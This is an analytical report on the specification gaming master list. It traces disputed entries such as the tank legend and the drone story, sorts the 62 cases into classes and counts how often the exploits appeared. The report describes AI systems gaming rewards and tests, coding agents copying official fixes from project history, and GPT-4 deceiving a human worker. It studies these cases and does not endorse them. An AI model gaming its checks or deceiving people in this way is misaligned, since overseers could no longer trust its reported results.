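One entry's only source is a 2013 comment on Hacker News, a discussion site, under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. The commenter described an image-classifying program that evolved a way to infer the right labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive, presumably because some files took longer to read.

A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh wrote about connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a reward scheme "to encourage speed and discourage hitting the bumper sensors". The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The tweet reached the master list through a Tumblr blog. The entry links to no video or code, and the tweet as quoted doesn't include the reward formula or the length of training.

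The story is technically plausible. The builder of *RoombaNet*, a small computer that rides on a Roomba, used it to control the robot with a neural network, through an interface that also reads the sensors. According to Explain That Stuff's *Roomba*, each wheel has its own motor and the wheels can turn in opposite directions, so each can run in reverse. This shows only that someone could have done it, so the tweet is a good illustration of a misspecified objective but very weak evidence that one occurred.

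### The disputed key

The researchers' own account of another entry changed. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms and collects keys and diamonds. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained an agent with a single recording of a person playing. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording, and as it improved they moved the starting point back until it could play the whole game. It scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. Partway through, a key reappeared, and the agent used it to take a different route.

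OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes published with the code, says the agent "learns to exploit a flaw in the emulator", the software that imitates the old games console. That December, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) called the same event "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", in which the key comes back after enough time has passed. If that is right, the game worked as built and the agent played it well.

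The master list still had the older wording in 2024, with a note that the key might be an intentional feature. It cites OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) as its source, but the post's body text doesn't mention the key. The key did come back, and the agent used it. Whether this was gaming depends on what the game's programmer intended, and neither of the researchers' accounts cites evidence about that. Salimans and Chen describe themselves as novice players who needed a tool for rewinding the game to make their recording. An experienced player might have recognised the returning key at once.

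Experienced players do help with the list's other entry from the same game. An agent called Go-Explore found a way to stay in the treasure room, the last room of a level, and collect points without limit. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a page for players, describes what looks like the same fault and credits Enrique Rodriguez with discovering it. The player pushes against the right-hand side until the music stops, and can then collect treasure until the score passes a million, but can never leave. This confirms that the game has the fault, regardless of what the agent did.

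### The tanks and the drone

The 2024 copy does not include two of the most widely repeated stories of AI going wrong, the tank detector that learned the weather and the drone that attacked its operator. Perhaps Krakovna turned them down or they were never submitted, but nobody could have filled in the original-source column for either one.

Branwen collected versions of the tank story and looked for the research behind it. The closest match was an early 1960s project at Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper reports no embarrassing failure, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the same research describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures, which would have left the network little information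 about whether a photograph was taken in sunshine.

Someone does seem to have raised the question about the weather. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled telling a speaker in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen suggests that people repeated the objection until it was taken for a finding, and that the researchers, whose later results were secret, published nothing to correct it. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

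Dropping the word "legend" helped the tank story spread. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman looked for the original study and found a 1992 article that introduces the story as "the legend of" one of the field's first applications. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words in a book published that year, but didn't call it a legend. Minsky, a founder of AI research, told it in 2011 alongside a similar story about sheet music. He said he had found the flaw in the music case himself, but he could say only that the tank case happened at "one of our research institutions".

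Branwen also found a newer story that had changed in the retelling. In 2017 a writer warned about what networks learn by accident, using the example of a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In the paper he was drawing on, the researchers had trained the bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it. The AI Incident Database has an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and the reports filed under it include *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essay that disputes the tank story.

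At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone trained to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

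The Society published this in its summary of the conference, and it spread quickly. Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* dates the correction on the Society's website to 2 June.

An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at a Florida base, so that denial alone would leave some doubt. Hamilton's retraction leaves much less doubt, since he was the only known source. Willison (2023), a blogger who had quoted the story on 1 June, added the correction to his post. PolitiFact traced another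 version, in a video, back to Hamilton's talk.

Hamilton said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. His claim is reasonable, because the master list contains real cases with a similar pattern. Evolved players in a strategy game learned to crash the game, since a player that lost was more likely to be eliminated, and an evolved tic-tac-toe player won by making its opponents run out of memory. But these cases are evidence only that a drone trained this way could find such a loophole, not that one did.

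## Simulator bugs and misspecified objectives, counted separately

The strategy-game players that crashed their game exploited a software fault, while the boat that circled for points exploited a misspecified objective. Krakovna's spreadsheet lists both under one heading and has no column to distinguish them, although the first suggests a need for better software and the second a need for better ways of stating what people want. Anyone who cites 62 entries as evidence that objectives are hard to write down is also counting bugs in physics engines, so the number of such bugs matters.

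### A rule for sorting the cases

Two classes aren't enough, because some entries involve neither a broken simulator nor a badly written formula. The rule used here has five. A coder asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Is it doubtful that the system gamed anything? This covers cases where nobody had set an objective, where the system did what its designer wanted in an odd way, and where it found no shortcut of its own.
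2. Did the fault lie in something learned, such as a reward model trained on people's judgments? Then the case is an error in a learned evaluator.
3. Did the test or the data give the answer away, or leave it within the system's reach? Then it is a leak.
4. Did a simulator, game, emulator or piece of hardware behave in a way its builders had not meant it to? Then it is an environment bug.
5. If every answer so far is no, the case is a misspecified objective.

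The order affects how a few entries are classified. For example, the evolved program that deleted its answer files could count as either a leak or a fault in the software that ran the test, and under this order it counts as a leak.

None of the questions is about whether the system meant to cheat. Even researchers who plant a flaw can't always tell. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which adds logical bugs to existing test environments as traps, acknowledges that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger the bug by accident.

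### One case from each class

The bicycle example involves a misspecified objective. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, they rewarded it for staying upright and for getting closer to the goal but didn't punish it for moving away, and it learned to ride in a stable loop around the goal.

Suppose a reward function gives an agent one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. An agent that circles between 30 and 10 metres from the goal gains 20 points per lap, so it can score more by continuing to circle than by reaching the goal. If the function also subtracted one point for each metre the agent moved away, each lap would total zero.

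The general form of that repair gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount. Over an endless run, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every route from the same start therefore receives the same total extra reward, which can't make a bad route look better than a good one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards without this property can change which behaviour is best.

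Feldt's aircraft braking example is an environment bug. An incoming plane hooks a cable, and the evolved software sets the pressure on two drums attached to it. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot, which is a sound objective for a carrier. The software exploited an overflow that turned an enormous force into zero. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes that work as an early influence on search-based software engineering.

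The robot hand shows an error in a learned evaluator. Christiano and colleagues showed a person pairs of short clips and fitted a reward model to the person's choices of which clip came closer to the goal. The person saw the scene from one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be holding it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote the team's remedy in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the digital evolution anthology. The team added visual cues that helped people judge depth. The reward model may have matched the person's judgments accurately, but those judgments were wrong, and under the rule the judge is part of the evaluator.

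The mushroom case is an example of a leak. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They reshuffled which objects were poisonous in every generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answer. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory inputs. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network needed only to remember whether its last meal had been good and do the opposite next time. Randomising the order removed this shortcut. The master list describes networks that classify mushrooms from "input images", which makes the case sound like a failure of vision, whereas the anthology's account concerns learning within a lifetime.

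The last class contains OpenAI's text generator with the reversed reward. The researchers were training it with a learned reward plus a penalty for drifting from ordinary language. Somebody reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the researchers say the text stayed fluent while the model pursued negative sentiment because the penalty was reversed too.

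The text generator case fits the definition of specification gaming, since the model satisfied the objective in the code and not the one the team intended. But unlike the boat, the model did not find a route that its designers had overlooked. The coded objective rewarded the opposite of what the team wanted, and any working training method would have produced the same result, so the lesson is about checking code.

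### The 62 entries

The counts below are original to this report. They are based on the short descriptions in the April 2024 copy and on the anthology's account where it covers the same case. A second coder would probably classify several entries differently.

The narrow reading applies the rule as written. The broad reading counts an entry as an environment bug whenever the environment allowed something the designer had presumably thought impossible, even if nothing malfunctioned. It also assigns each doubtful entry to the nearest other class.

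| Class | Narrow | Broad | Entries under the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | 22 | 21 | bicycle, boat race, CycleGAN, dying to teleport, Eurisko's false authorship, falling creatures, pole-vaulting creatures, football, passing in Go, Lego, line-following robot, long legs, ball in the leg joint, radio oscillator, Elevator Action, pancake, pinball, repaired sorting program, Road Runner, Roomba, soccer, paused Tetris |
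| Environment bug | 19 | 33 | aircraft, moved table, ceiling, clapping creatures, floor collisions, leg-hooking walker, twitching creatures, spinning Half Cheetah, hide-and-seek, carbon atoms, Montezuma treasure room, vanishing hockey player, Q*bert cliff, Q*bert million, Sonic, crashed strategy game, tic-tac-toe, robots walking up walls, wall sensor |
| Error in a learned evaluator | 8 | 6 | goal classifier, reward models for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Private Eye, robot hand, model-based planner, World Models |
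| Leak in the test or data | 4 | 2 | mushrooms, organisms playing dead, deleted answer files, hard-drive timing |
| Doubtful as gaming | 9 | 0 | Eurisko's fleet, disabled gripper, disconnected logic gate, Montezuma key, running gaits, suffocating creatures, cannibals, superweapons, text generator |

Environment bugs make up 31 percent of the list on the narrow reading and 53 percent on the broad one. Misspecified objectives make up about a third on both readings, although four entries leave the class and three join it between the two.

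The classification of all 14 entries that move into the environment class depends on what counts as a fault. Four come from the misspecified objectives, and the most instructive is the oscillator. Bird and Layzell asked an evolutionary algorithm to build a circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz wave, and removed the capacitors that normally keep time. Their fitness function rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to the target and a steady rhythm. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was using the tracks of its board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

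On the narrow reading, this is a misspecified objective, because the circuit board behaved normally and the fitness function rewarded amplified noise that stayed steady over a 2-millisecond sample. Dharna and colleagues classify it, also accurately, as an environmental weakness, because the circuit relied on the laboratory around it.

The other three are the football player that kicked the ball out of play to get an open goal from the throw-in, the pinball agent that nudged the table without setting off its tilt mechanism, and Eurisko's rule that wrote its own name on other rules' successes. In each case, the designer apparently assumed that something would stop the behaviour.

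World Models is harder to place. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. A commenter under *Specification gaming examples in AI* chose it as a favourite and compared it to gaining superpowers by hacking the Matrix. The imitation determined whether a fireball hit the player, so in effect it supplied the score, and under the narrow reading it counts as a learned evaluator. It could equally be called a simulator with a bug, which is how it counts under the broad reading. The entry about planners that exploit errors in a learned model changes category for the same reason. Two leaks also count as simulator bugs under the broad reading, because the evolved programs reached files and disk timings that a better-sealed test would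 have kept from them.

The remaining six come from the doubtful class. The disconnected logic gate belongs to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. It did so perfectly, but depended on the laboratory's temperature and on parts of the chip that weren't wired in. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* classifies it as an unexpected but valid solution, which seems right, since the circuit did the task Thompson set.

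Some of the 19 could also be classified differently, including the carbon atoms example. William Punch worked with physicists who supplied a formula for the energy between carbon atoms, and evolution searched for low-energy arrangements. It put every atom at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model hadn't accounted for that case. The formula was both the simulator and the fitness function, so the anthology's organisers call it misspecified, while the master list describes an "edge case in the physics model".

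The entry in which a robot arm moved the table instead of sliding the block across it may reflect an omission rather than a malfunction. The two accounts of the Q*bert cliff trick disagree. In this Atari game, a character hops around a pyramid of platforms, pursued by enemies. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player that repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge by jumping too. According to the master list, the kill earns enough points for an extra life, in which case the game worked as built. According to the anthology, a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The count follows the anthology because the Freiburg researchers helped write it. If all three entries were reclassified, the number of environment bugs would fall to 16, so the plausible range runs from about a quarter of the list to about half.

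Nobody disputes that the team's other Q*bert case is a simulator bug. After the player completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the player kept earning points, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

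### Who supplied the bugs

The share of bugs also varies by collector. On the narrow reading, environment bugs make up seven of the 14 entries from the digital evolution anthology (a half), two of Branwen's ten (a fifth) and ten of the other 38 (about a quarter). Numbers this small would vary somewhat by chance, but we would expect the anthology's share to be high because its organisers asked for surprises from people who evolve creatures in home-made simulators, and gave bug exploits their own chapter.

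The entries on learned evaluators depend even more on particular people. Jan Leike contributed five of the eight, and all of his entries are in this class. The eight cases come from only five projects, while the 19 bugs come from 17 projects and the 22 misspecified objectives from 21. The size of the class reflects what one well-placed researcher was reading in 2018 and 2019, and is almost no evidence of how often trained reward models fail.

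Nine of the 19 bugs link to a video or an image, as do 19 of the other 43 entries. These proportions are almost the same, so the entries don't support the idea that bugs get onto lists because a creature flying off the screen makes a good video.

### Other collections, same rule

The anthology has 13 exploits under "misspecified fitness functions" and 10 under "unintended debugging". Counting stories with their own headings instead reverses the majority, with five under fitness functions and six under debugging, because several stories contain more than one exploit. Krcah's jumping creatures first grew into towers and then learned to flip. The program-repair software deleted the answer files, met a limit on processor use by producing programs that slept forever, and turned a faulty sorting program into one that always returned an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted.

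Applying the five-class rule to those 23 exploits changes some labels. Three of the 13 are leaks: the mushrooms, the deleted files and the digital organisms that played dead when they recognised Ofria's test inputs. Two more are the carbon exploits, which count separately because the physicists' patched model allowed a second impossible result before they ended the collaboration. Two of the exploits under debugging are doubtful. One is the robot arm that forced its disabled gripper open. The other is an arm whose main motor had been switched off by a software bug that nobody noticed, but which still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round until the whole arm turned. This is nearly the opposite of gaming, because the arm worked around a bug to do what the researchers wanted.

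Dharna and colleagues' chapter on reward hacking lists six cases of exploited reward or score functions and six of environmental weakness. The second group includes the oscillator, World Models, and GPT-4 getting a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers suggested hiring the worker and relayed the messages, though the model made up its own excuse about poor eyesight. The case is disturbing as an example of deception but doubtful as an example of gaming. Another doubtful case comes from researchers who removed the rule that restarts a simulated walker when it falls. They wanted to see what gaits would appear, so a figure gliding along on its hips was the kind of result they were looking for.

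The criterion for a famous case has to be fixed before counting, or the coder will remember the cases that suit the argument. Here, a case must appear on the master list and in at least one of three documents written for a wider readership: the 2020 DeepMind post, the reward-hacking chapter of *AI Finds A Way*, and Rudner and Toner's CSET brief, *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*. Ten cases qualify. The boat, the Lego brick, the robot hand and the leg-hooking walker are in the post. The brief adds tic-tac-toe, the robots that wiggled up walls and hide-and-seek. The chapter repeats some of these and adds CycleGAN, World Models and the oscillator. The criterion leaves out Rogero's three early examples because they come from the post.

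| Class (narrow reading) | Master list | Digital evolution anthology | *AI Finds A Way*, reward hacking | Famous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | 22 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Environment bug | 19 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Learned evaluator | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leak | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| Environment bugs, broad reading | 33 | 13 | 6 | 6 |

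The narrow share of environment bugs varies from 17 percent in *AI Finds A Way* to 43 percent in the anthology. Much of this variation comes from how collectors treat cases in which nothing was broken but the environment offered an opening. The broad share is between 50 and 60 percent in every collection, but this agreement is less impressive than it looks because the collections share cases. Bugs don't seem much more common among famous cases, making up four of the ten, compared with three in ten on the whole list. That difference is too small to be conclusive with only ten cases. None of the doubtful cases is famous by this criterion.

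### What a bug exploit is evidence of

A sceptic can argue that the 19 bugs are not evidence about objectives. When Sims bred creatures to jump, some clapped two body parts together at the corners, set off an error in the collision code and shot into the air. The fault was in the simulated physics, not in his measure of jumping. On this view, such cases show that optimisation finds bugs in software, which any tester would expect, and they would occur even if people could state perfectly what they wanted.

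Some of the literature makes the same distinction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has separate rows for reward hacking and simulator bugs in its table of common faults. In the first case the engineer looks for a loophole in the reward, and in the second checks whether a hand-scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe specification gaming as exploiting "a poor choice of what they are rewarded for". Read literally, that excludes Sims's creatures, but it is a passing description in a post about a different problem, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. The anthology's organisers connect only their misspecified fitness functions to AI safety, and value the bug exploits mainly because they reveal bugs without extra effort.

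Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem underlying bug exploits is "a failure of abstraction". They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that these exploits may seem amusing but irrelevant to the real world, where there are no simulator bugs. The designer of the leg-hooking walker assumed that the simulated physics was sound, and that assumption was an unwritten part of the task specification. Similarly, the designer of a system that directs real traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes. As tasks grow more complicated, designers will make more such assumptions without noticing.

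Several entries support this. The radio circuit, the logic gate and the program that inferred image labels from a hard drive all exploited physical machines, so removing the simulator doesn't remove the problem. A newer case from *AI Finds A Way* is an even better example. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack, and were surprised when it succeeded 40 percent of the time. The agent was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters change into other monsters at random, so eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle and the success check accepted it. The game worked as built, but the check relied on the assumption that whatever looks like the Oracle is the Oracle, and earlier algorithms had never found the case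 in which this is false.

Treating simulator bugs as misspecified objectives goes too far in the case of the Q*bert agent that scored about a million points through a bug. The Freiburg team assumed that the game awarded points correctly, but so had everyone else for decades, including the developers. If that assumption counts as misspecifying the task, then so does every surprise the researcher dislikes, and no bug could count as merely a bug. The word "misspecified" would then not help researchers decide what to fix.

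In her retrospective on the list, Krakovna instead distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. Reward gaming exploits a badly designed reward function, as with the boat. Reward tampering exploits a reward function that is wrongly implemented or that the system can affect, and her example is the Q*bert agent's million points. She treats an agent taking control of the channel that delivers its reward as a different kind of event, and says the list has no real case of it.

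Only about four of the 19 bugs fit her second category cleanly. In the aircraft, carbon, Q*bert million and wall-sensor cases, the recorded value was wrong: a force recorded as zero was not zero, and a sensor registered contact when nothing touched it. In most of the others the value was accurate. Sims's clapping creatures did rise to the height he measured, but the simulator should never have allowed it. A distinction between the design and implementation of the reward has no obvious place for a correctly measured reward in a faulty simulator, and most of the bugs on the list are of that kind.

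How researchers fix a case also affects how it is classified, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. In the hide-and-seek game, hiders at first won by running away forever across an endless plain, carrying a wall behind them. The team added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area, and Dharna and colleagues file the case under environments partly because the fix changed both the environment and the reward. In StarCraft II, a war game, agents learned to walk out of the zone where they had control, and the game's competent built-in program then took over and won for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have filed the case under reward functions if the researchers had penalised the handover instead.

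A strong optimiser in a complicated simulator can find one hole after another, as it can in a formula. This weakens the reply to Krakovna's argument from fifty loopholes that bugs, unlike objectives, stay fixed once someone patches them. Some bugs do stay fixed. After the NERO team closed the hole that let robots walk up walls, the robots went round, and Sims's creatures evolved realistic movement once he had repaired his physics. But the StarCraft agents had earlier been letting enemies regenerate their shields so as to damage them again for more reward, and they found the handover after the researchers had closed that loophole. The hide-and-seek players went on to surf on boxes and push ramps through walls.

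The number of relevant entries therefore depends on the claim. Excluding the doubtful cases, 53 of the 62 entries are relevant to the claim that optimisation finds routes designers overlooked. Only 22, from 21 projects, are relevant to the claim that people find it hard to put what they want into a formula, so citing the whole list for that claim overstates the number of examples almost threefold. Those 22 failures are still varied enough to show that the mistake takes many forms. The eight learned-evaluator cases support a related point, that replacing the formula with human judgment or a trained model creates new openings to exploit.

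Leaks have the fewest surviving entries of any class except the doubtful ones, but they may have grown the most in importance. Developers now train coding agents on old bugs from public software projects. They restore each project to its state before the fix, then run hidden tests on the agent's work. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) explains that careless preparation can leave later history in the project, including the fix itself, and treats recovering that history as reward hacking.

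*Maco-RL* (2026) found agents doing this in training and evaluation. On one task from Django, a widely used web framework, the model used a standard command to look up the official fix, changed the function accordingly and checked the result. Elsewhere it copied a finished implementation from a folder of leftover build files. The team removed the histories, spare copies and build files, and protected the tests against tampering. These agents exploited a flaw in ordinary software of the kind that agents meet outside training, so the objection about simulator bugs doesn't apply to them. The 2024 copy has four leaks, including the mushrooms, and none involves an agent that looked up the answer in a project's history.

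## Run counts in the original experiments

Sorting the entries by cause does not show how often each behaviour occurred. Only two of the 62 descriptions in *Specification Gaming Examples* indicate this. Hiders in the hide-and-seek game ran away endlessly "in rare cases", and the monsters in the World Models entry did not fire "in some rollouts" (play-throughs). A third entry mentions that "several" evolved players learned to crash the strategy game. The original papers contain more detail, but often no number either.

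### Q*bert: one training run in three

The best-documented case is the player that scored nearly a million points through a bug. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a newer one that OpenAI had used on Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, ran each copy through one game, and averaged the 50 best into the next network. They trained three networks for each of eight games, each for ten hours on 400 processors, then played 30 test games with each finished network.

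The three Q*bert networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. A single test game worth a million points would add about 33,000 to an average over 30 games, so only the first network can have used the bug. Even that network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, although the games differed only in a short random delay at the start. Eight games at about 987,000 points each would produce its whole average. The master list quotes this passage of the paper, but the quotation ends one sentence before the 22 failures are mentioned.

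The rate depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Cases of the million-point bug | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Training runs on Q*bert | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Test games by the network that found the bug | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Atari games | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Training runs on all eight games | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| Test games on all eight games | 8 of 720 | 1.1% |

These figures cover only the setting the team used for its main comparison. They leave out the trick of luring an enemy off the edge, for which the paper gives no count. They also rest on very few runs, and one success in three runs is compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 91 percent.

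Training time mattered too. The team also tested each network after about a fifth of the full training. At that point no Q*bert network trained with the simple strategy averaged more than 8,000 points, so a team that could train only that long would have had no bug to report.

### Hide-and-seek: a regular result and a rare one

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents against each other. The researchers ran the main experiment three times. Hiders earn 1 point when no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise, and seekers get the reverse. Agents can grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Hiders began building forts after about 25 million games. Seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million, and 10 million games later hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

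The researchers expected that to be the last development. But after 380 million games in total, seekers were climbing from the locked ramps onto boxes and "surfing" them to the forts. This worked because an agent holding a box can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well.

Baker and colleagues present surfing as the normal fifth stage of six. They give no separate count for the three runs, but they compare seven versions of the arena. In all three versions with randomly placed walls, training went through all six stages. In the four versions without walls, it stopped after two or four stages, before surfing.

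The phrase "in rare cases" therefore describes only one of the four exploits in the list's entry, the endless running, and only in training without a penalty for leaving the arena. The researchers give no count for it, but they report a milder version in two of the four arenas without walls, where hiders settled on running away behind boxes they carried as shields.

In OpenAI's post about the project, the same team wrote that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment. Both remarks can be true, since this one is about building environments in general and the other is about a single exploit. It is less clear how to classify surfing. The paper's abstract includes it in six phases of strategy, as evidence that competition produces sophisticated behaviour, but the closing discussion lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent.

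The list omits one surprise from the project. In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the opening phase, when seekers can't move, and walled them in. The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for going near the walls, but the hiders still trapped the seekers in every one. Whether this is gaming or just good play is debatable, since the food was safe, but it happened much more often than "in rare cases".

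### World Models and the jumping creatures

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gives no count for the fireball trick, which appeared in "initial experiments" during "some rollouts". It does report an arguably more useful measurement. The player trains inside a neural network's imitation of the game, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained players at five settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness the imitation adds, and then tested each player in 100 rounds of the real game.

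| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two players with nearly perfect scores in the imitation had learned nothing useful for the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the imitation fail to fire whatever the player does, so a player can get a perfect score without the exploit. The exploit became harder to find with more randomness, and the player trained at 1.15 comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task. The list includes the exploit but leaves out the success at 1.15.

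There are no run counts for Krcah's jumping creatures. The digital evolution anthology reports that motionless towers appeared "occasionally" in his first experiments. Other creatures in those experiments, about 15 cm tall, did jump, reaching about 7 cm off the ground. The behavior included in the list comes from his second set of experiments, in which "some" creatures flipped.

| Case | How often it appeared | What became of the system |
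|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, million-point bug | 1 of 3 training runs, then 8 of 30 test games | The other two networks scored under 17,000 |
| Q*bert, luring the enemy | No count | It stopped trying to finish the level |
| Hide-and-seek, box surfing | 3 of 7 arena versions, no count by run | Hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| Hide-and-seek, endless running | "In rare cases", no count | The team added a penalty |
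| World Models, fireballs | "Some rollouts", no count | The final player solved the real game |
| Krcah, towers | "Occasionally", no count | Other creatures jumped |
| Krcah, flips | "Some" creatures, no count | Not stated |
| GenProg, deleted files and empty list | "Sometimes", no count | Researchers changed the tests and got repaired programs |

### The patches that GenProg's tests accepted

GenProg evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. The anthology calls it "often successful", and its developers had reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the published patches behind that figure, and those for two related tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

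For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, no patch produced the right output even on the inputs of the tests it had passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, which usually signals success, and ignored its output. The other 18 bugs had patches that produced the right output on those inputs, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two of them.

| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Patch gives right output on the test inputs | Patch is correct |
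|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Of the 55 reported repairs, 53 (96 percent) passed the acceptance test without fixing the bug. Those 53 are 50 percent of the full set of 105 bugs, but 36 of the 105 turned out to be deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs.

Most of these failures were dull. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, 104 amounted to removing a piece of the program or making it stop early. Deleting the code that handles one kind of input can stop the program from crashing on it, and the tests may never detect what else was lost. Some patches removed useful features or opened security holes. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It produced correct patches for three bugs, as many as the best of the other tools.

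These repairs fit the definition of specification gaming because they met the literal objective of passing the tests without achieving the intended outcome, a working program. Qi and colleagues don't call them hacks, though, and someone could object that they are bad repairs rather than gaming. Most would probably fail Krakovna's requirement that an entry be a clear hack. The two GenProg entries she did accept, the deleted answer files and the empty list, come from other experiments and are much funnier.

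According to the anthology, researchers in each of its GenProg stories eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the tests or forbidding certain tricks. But when Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and re-ran the tool on the bugs it had got wrong, GenProg produced no patches.

They suggest two reasons. First, correct patches may have been missing from the set of changes that GenProg could make. A later system could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were within GenProg's range. Second, the score gave evolution little guidance, because most of the programs initially failed just one test, so a partial repair scored no better than no repair.

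Other researchers had used and studied these patches for some time without discovering the problem. In one earlier study, programmers answered maintenance questions about code containing GenProg patches, and nothing in the published account suggests that any of them thought the patches were wrong. Qi and colleagues could check the patches because GenProg's developers had released them, along with their tools. Qi's team also asked the developers of another system, PAR, for its patches several times but never received them.

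### Flawed rewards and exploited rewards

GenProg's figures show how often flawed tests led to wrong results. For rewards that people write by hand, the evidence comes in two parts. If we set aside bugs in the environment,

project rate = share of projects with a flawed reward × share of flawed rewards that the agent exploits

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied the second factor in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed rewards across four environments, trained agents on each, and scored the agents with the true reward. They also looked for sudden changes in behaviour as they made the models larger.

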